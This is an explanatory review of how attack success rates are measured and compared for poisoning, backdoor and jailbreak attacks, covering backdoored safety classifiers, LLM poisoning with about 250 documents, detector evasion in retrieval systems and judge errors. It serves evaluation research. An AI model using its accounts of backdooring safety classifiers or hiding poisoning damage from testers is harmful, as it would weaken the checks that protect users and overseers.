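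Even a threshold set on real conversations can miss its target rate if the conversations come from another product. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but on Anthropic's live traffic those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. By contrast, the jailbreak detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had more than twice its nominal FPR on real users' prompts. *ConformalGuard* (2026) illustrates the effect of a small error with a phishing filter that sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day at its intended FPR of 1%. At an actual rate of 1.5%, it would send 750.

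### Two success rates for a poisoned classifier

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that poisoned training data can put a backdoor in a safety classifier without a loss of general robustness that testers would be likely to notice. They measured two success rates:

- the share of harmful inputs carrying the trigger that the classifier failed to flag
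- the share of ordinary attacks, without the trigger, that it failed to flag

If poisoning raised the success rate of ordinary attacks, the developers might notice the damage before release. Bowers and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% FPR, so the success rate of ordinary attacks is one minus the TPR on those attacks. They also ran the same tests on clean classifiers, trained each version three times, and plotted every run separately.

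The thresholds were set on about 5,000 benign biology questions from WildChat, medical exams, GPQA, MMLU and other sources. Only about 50 of these questions score above each threshold, so the estimated false-positive rate has a relative error of roughly 28%. The false-positive rate was calculated on the same questions used to set the thresholds, so it matches the target by construction.

The mixture of sources matters more than the sampling error. If hard exam questions made up a tenth of the set and had an FPR of 10%, they alone would use up the whole 1% allowance. The FPR on live traffic could be far lower. For example, if 5% of live messages concerned biology and the classifier flagged 1% of those and nothing else, the overall rate would be 0.05%. Bowers and colleagues' success rates may therefore not apply to a classifier with a threshold set on live traffic.

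A replication on one of Anthropic's internal classifiers instead used a fixed threshold, flagging every input that scored above 0.5. The FPR was reportedly similar for all the models, but the rates are not given. Neither poisoned model missed many more ordinary attacks than the clean one. Unless the FPRs were close, this is not good evidence that the damage was hidden from tests on ordinary attacks, because a higher FPR can mask a loss of detection. The replication also had only one training run for each amount of poison, so small differences could be chance.

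### What fixed test attacks can show

Bowers and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks to estimate whether testers would notice the damage from poisoning. The comparison is fair because the clean and poisoned classifiers receive the same inputs. If the poisoned classifier misses many more attacks, a developer who runs the same test would have a reason to investigate.

If the results are about equal, the damage could still show up on attacks outside the set. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that human testers, who refine their attacks as they go, might have noticed losses that the fixed sets missed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommend regular testing by people.

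A test set can contain many attacks but cover few questions. Sharma and colleagues' held-out test had 5,681 jailbreak attempts, all targeting the same ten questions. In their trial with human testers, which also used ten questions, the hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A test set with different questions could therefore give a very different success rate.

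In practice, a poisoned classifier may differ from a clean one on a fixed set of examples without anyone noticing. Bowers and colleagues could compare each poisoned classifier with a clean one, but a developer whose training data has been poisoned may not have a clean one. Some classifiers from clean training runs also missed attacks in the easier of the two internal test sets, so a few misses there would not look suspicious.

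Human testers can search more widely, but they find so few serious failures that their counts are a poor measure of a modest decline in robustness. They found one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system in about 1,700 hours. If that was the system's typical rate, testers who spent the same time on a classifier twice as easy to break would still find at most one about 40% of the time.

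## When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on choices made before the attack begins, such as how much training data the attacker controls and how many tries count as one attempt. Two critical studies, one of image classifiers and one of chat models, examined comparisons between ASRs that rest on different choices.

### Four attacks under changed conditions

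In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-examined four attacks that subtly alter training images but leave the labels correct. Two, feature collision and convex polytope, try to make a model mislabel one particular image. The other two, the clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors, target any image that carries a small patch.

All four had published results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, but the experiments had little else in common. The attacker altered 5 images in one and 800 in another. Some victims trained a whole network and others only its last layer. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt each set-up as faithfully as they could, ran 100 trials with randomly drawn targets, and then changed one condition at a time:

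| Attack | Altered images | Original set-up | ResNet-18 as the victim | Smaller alterations | Usual training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 92% | 4% | 7% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | 88% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 86% | 80% | 10% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 69% | 18% | 59% | 11% |

ResNet-18 is a common image network, which the convex polytope test already used. "Usual training methods" means stochastic gradient descent, with randomly cropped and flipped training images. (For convex polytope in that column, the main text gives 19% and the appendix 12%.)

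Feature collision has the highest success rate in the original set-ups, the lowest against ResNet-18, and the highest again with the usual training methods. With 100 trials, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, so these changes are too large to be explained by chance.

The evidence on targets is more mixed. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success changes dramatically with the pair of classes involved. But when they used the original papers' pairs instead of random ones, success fell only from 92% to 80% for feature collision and from 88% to 83% for convex polytope, and the second drop could easily be chance. Flipping the target image left to right cut feature collision's success much more, to 7%.

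They then built a benchmark in which every attack had the same targets, budget and limit on visible changes. The four attacks succeeded between 5% and 33% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the victim trained only the last layer and the attacker knew the rest of the network. None succeeded more than 3% of the time when the victim trained the whole network from scratch.

Testing attacks under common conditions still did not produce a single ranking. Bullseye polytope, a newer attack, reached 85% in the first of these tests but only 2.3% in the second, where another newer attack, Witches' Brew, reached 26%. A benchmark makes a comparison fair for the conditions it fixes, but an attack that does badly on the benchmark may still work in the setting its inventors designed it for.

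Testing remained inconsistent after the benchmark appeared. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences reported an ASR, but only 48% reported accuracy on clean data. For papers from security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. *SoK* also tested defences on ImageNet, a large image collection. Several brought accuracy close to zero, so a low ASR there would not show that the defence worked.

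### Why a percentage does not fix the budget

Researchers usually state the poisoning budget as a share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues held that share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, keeping each attack's original set-up otherwise:

| Training images | Altered images | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 100% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 88% | 10% |
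| 40,000 | 400 | 43% | 68% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 26% | 92% |

Which attack is stronger at a budget of 1% therefore depends on the size of the training set.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked in every size with 250, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The same share of the smallest model's would be about 12 documents, almost certainly too few.

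The number of poisoned examples alone is not enough either, since the convex polytope attack became weaker as the number of altered images rose from 5 to 500. A study should give both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set.

The budget can also affect whether a detector catches the attack. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, the AUC of two detectors fell from 0.999 with one planted document to 0.46 with five. Both detectors compare the relevance scores of the five retrieved documents, so a single planted document stands out, but when all five are planted, there are no legitimate documents to compare them with.

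On one set of 100 questions, the attack with one document produced the attacker's answer 60 times, and each detector caught 59 of those at the threshold for a nominal 1% false-positive rate (FPR). With five documents, the attack produced that answer 96 times, and the detectors caught none. The ASR after detection rose from 1% to 96%. If researchers had tested one attack with one document and another with five, the number of documents could account for the entire difference in ASR.

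### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the problem in more general terms. An ASR is an estimate of some underlying probability of success, and what researchers really want to compare are the two probabilities. The comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence: the two probabilities are quantities that it makes sense to compare.
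- Measurement validity: each ASR accurately measures the probability it stands for.

They compare a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

Their running example is jailbreaks of chat models. An earlier study had reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient on the same model. Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 model settings, or 392 answers per harmful request. A scoring program picked the most promising answer, and the attack succeeded if that answer was harmful. Greedy Coordinate Gradient drew one answer per request.

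If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, so a method that fails 99% of the time on a single attempt can have an ASR of 98% if one success in 392 attempts is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the rival method 392 attempts per request, using prompts from the 500 candidates it had already produced while searching for a good one.

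Readers cannot use the formula to convert a published ASR for one attempt into an ASR for many, because p varies between requests. Suppose the average success rate on one attempt is 20%. If every request has a 20% chance, nearly all will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. But if one fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR after 49 attempts is still 20%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in their own experiments. Raising a model's temperature, which makes its answers more varied, hardly changed the average success rate of a single attempt except at the highest settings. But it spread the successes over more requests, so the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose.

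The baseline needs the same number of attempts as the attack. In a large study of 17 jailbreaks, the best one reached 88% on Llama 2 7B with about 50 attempts per request, while unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time with one attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. This reduced the jailbreak's apparent advantage from 57 points to 5, and the remaining 5 points mean little because the two studies used different programs to judge success.

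A success rate over repeated attempts is a fair measure when the attacker can keep trying without added effort or risk. But most detectors give the same file the same score every time, so the attacker needs a new variant for each attempt, and each flagged variant may alert the operator.

### When the judge of success makes mistakes

Someone, or more often another language model, has to decide whether a chat model's answer was harmful enough to count as a success. Let a be the true success rate. The judge has its own TPR, the share of real successes it recognises, and its own FPR, the share of failures it counts as successes. Real successes add TPRⱼ × a to the measured rate, where J stands for the judge, and failures add FPRⱼ × (1 − a), so

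expected ASR = TPRⱼ × a + FPRⱼ × (1 − a).

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates still differ, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes. Their figures imply these error rates:

| | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Judge's accuracy | True rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
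| First system | 76% | 16% | 80% | 50% | 46% |
| Second system | 90% | 30% | 80% | 50% | 60% |

They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, a jailbreak had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the same jailbreak had an ASR of 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

*Prevented is Not Protected* reports a similar reversal between two defences. When any mention of the attacker's answer counted as a success, 46 of 100 attacks succeeded against TrustRAG and 42 against KeywordAgg. When a language model judged whether the answer endorsed the attacker's claim, 7 succeeded against TrustRAG and 20 against KeywordAgg. The second criterion is closer to what matters, since TrustRAG's answers often mentioned the claim to question it. But in a human check of 95 answers, the judge was undecided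 on 26, so the lower counts do not mean all the other answers were safe.

If the judge's error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPRⱼ) / (TPRⱼ − FPRⱼ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from answers whose correct labels are known. In the example, the correction gives the true rate of 50% for both systems.

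Applying the same correction to both systems can also make the comparison worse. If the researchers measured the judge's errors on a mixture of answers from both systems, they would find a TPR of about 83% and an FPR of about 23%. Correcting both success rates with those averages gives 38% and 62%, which widens a spurious gap of 14 points to about 23. Fiedler (2026) analyses this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and reports a worse case in real data, where a shared correction on biology questions confidently favoured the less accurate model.

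Measuring the judge's errors separately for each system avoids that bias but needs more labelled answers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two test conditions separately and got an interval of −15 to +20 points for their difference, too wide to tell which was higher.

For an ordinary detector, nobody has to judge the verdict, because the software either flags a file or doesn't. The uncertainty lies in whether the file was really bad. Suppose a share w of the "malware" in a test set is in fact harmless, and the detector treats those files like other harmless ones. They pass with probability 1 − FPR, so the measured ASR for evasion is

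(1 − w) × a + w × (1 − FPR).

If the true ASR is 10%, the FPR is 1% and 5% of the files labelled malicious are actually benign, the measured ASR will be about 14.5%, because the detector passes nearly all of the benign files and each one counts as a successful attack. A second study of the same attack with perfect labels would report 10%. Counting only files that the clean model detects would remove most of the mislabelled ones, unless that model had learned from the same wrong labels.

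That can happen when training and test labels come from the same antivirus engines. The ASR in *Trust Under Siege* avoids this problem because its only target is TikTok, which everyone agrees is harmless.

Safety classifiers for chat models involve both kinds of uncertainty. The system records whether the classifier flagged an exchange, but a judge must decide whether an unflagged answer was harmful. The requests may also be mislabelled. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from the study of 17 jailbreaks. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

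### Two attacks that change places

Detectors add the threshold to the list of things that can make a comparison fail. Suppose two poisoning attacks each try to hide the same 100 malicious files, all of which the clean model catches at both FPR limits. After recalibration, both poisoned models happen to have a threshold of 0.97 for an FPR of 0.1% and 0.80 for an FPR of 1%. The files' scores are as follows:

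| Score on the poisoned model (invented figures) | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.97 | 10 files | 40 files |
| Above 0.80, up to 0.97 | 80 files | 5 files |
| 0.80 or below | 10 files | 55 files |
| ASR at 0.1% FPR | 90% | 60% |
| ASR at 1% FPR | 10% | 55% |

Attack A lowers nearly every score a little, which is enough to evade detection only when the threshold is very high. Attack B greatly lowers the scores of about half of the files and barely changes the rest. B is the greater threat to an operator who can tolerate an FPR of 1%, while A is the greater threat to one who needs 0.1%. The ranking of detectors can also reverse when the FPR changes, as it did in the Android study.

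Both papers on these attacks could be accurate and still mislead a reader. If the first reported only the ASR at a 0.1% false-positive rate and the second only the ASR at 1%, a reader would compare 90% with 55% and conclude that attack A was much stronger, although that is true at only one of the two rates.

### What has to match

For two ASRs on detectors, Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions translate into these requirements:

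| What to match | What this means in practice |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule | The same FPR limit for every model, with a new threshold for each poisoned one |
| Calibration data | The same clean benign items, separate from the training and test data |
| Denominator | The same rule for which items count, and preferably the same items |
| Clean baseline | The clean model's errors on those items, with the same amount of training data |
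| Budget | The same number of poisoned examples in a training set of the same size |
| Attempts | The same number of variants or prompts for each goal |
| Targets | The same targets, or random draws from the same population |
| Training runs | The same number of runs, with results for all of them |

The last row is needed because reporting only the best of several training runs hides repeated attempts. If an attack works in 30% of training runs, the best of five will succeed 83% of the time. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* avoids this by reporting the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

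Chouldechova and colleagues point out that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. For example, the same threshold can give two detectors different FPRs, so matching their FPRs can require different thresholds.

Some mismatches are harmless because the direction of their effect is known. More attempts can only raise an attack's ASR, so if one attack does better with a single attempt than another does with 392, its advantage is real. For a given poisoned model, a stricter FPR limit can only help malware get through, provided that the set of counted files stays the same. So if an evasion attack has a higher ASR at 1% FPR than a rival has at 0.1%, it would also have the higher ASR if both were measured at either limit. The same reasoning is unreliable for the poisoning budget, since more poison sometimes lowers the ASR.

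### When one success is enough

Much security testing doesn't require comparable success rates, because it aims to find out whether something can go wrong, and a single success shows that it can. If a tester gets a chat model to give working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer has a problem to fix, regardless of the success rate or who else has tried. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of testing as an "existence proof" and limit their criticism to rates that people might compare.

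Strict matching could be harmful if it discouraged researchers from publishing a serious weakness they had found only once. It also costs money. Schwarzschild and colleagues had to retrain a model for each of their 100 trials, and they cut the number of trials to 25 for their most expensive test.

However, a single success proves less about poisoning than about jailbreaks, because clean detectors miss some malware too, so one missed file is no sign of a backdoor. To show that a poisoning attack can work, a researcher does not need a second attack for comparison, but does need to show at least that a clean model catches the same file with the trigger in place. Preferably, several clean models should catch it, because retraining alone can change the verdict on a borderline file.
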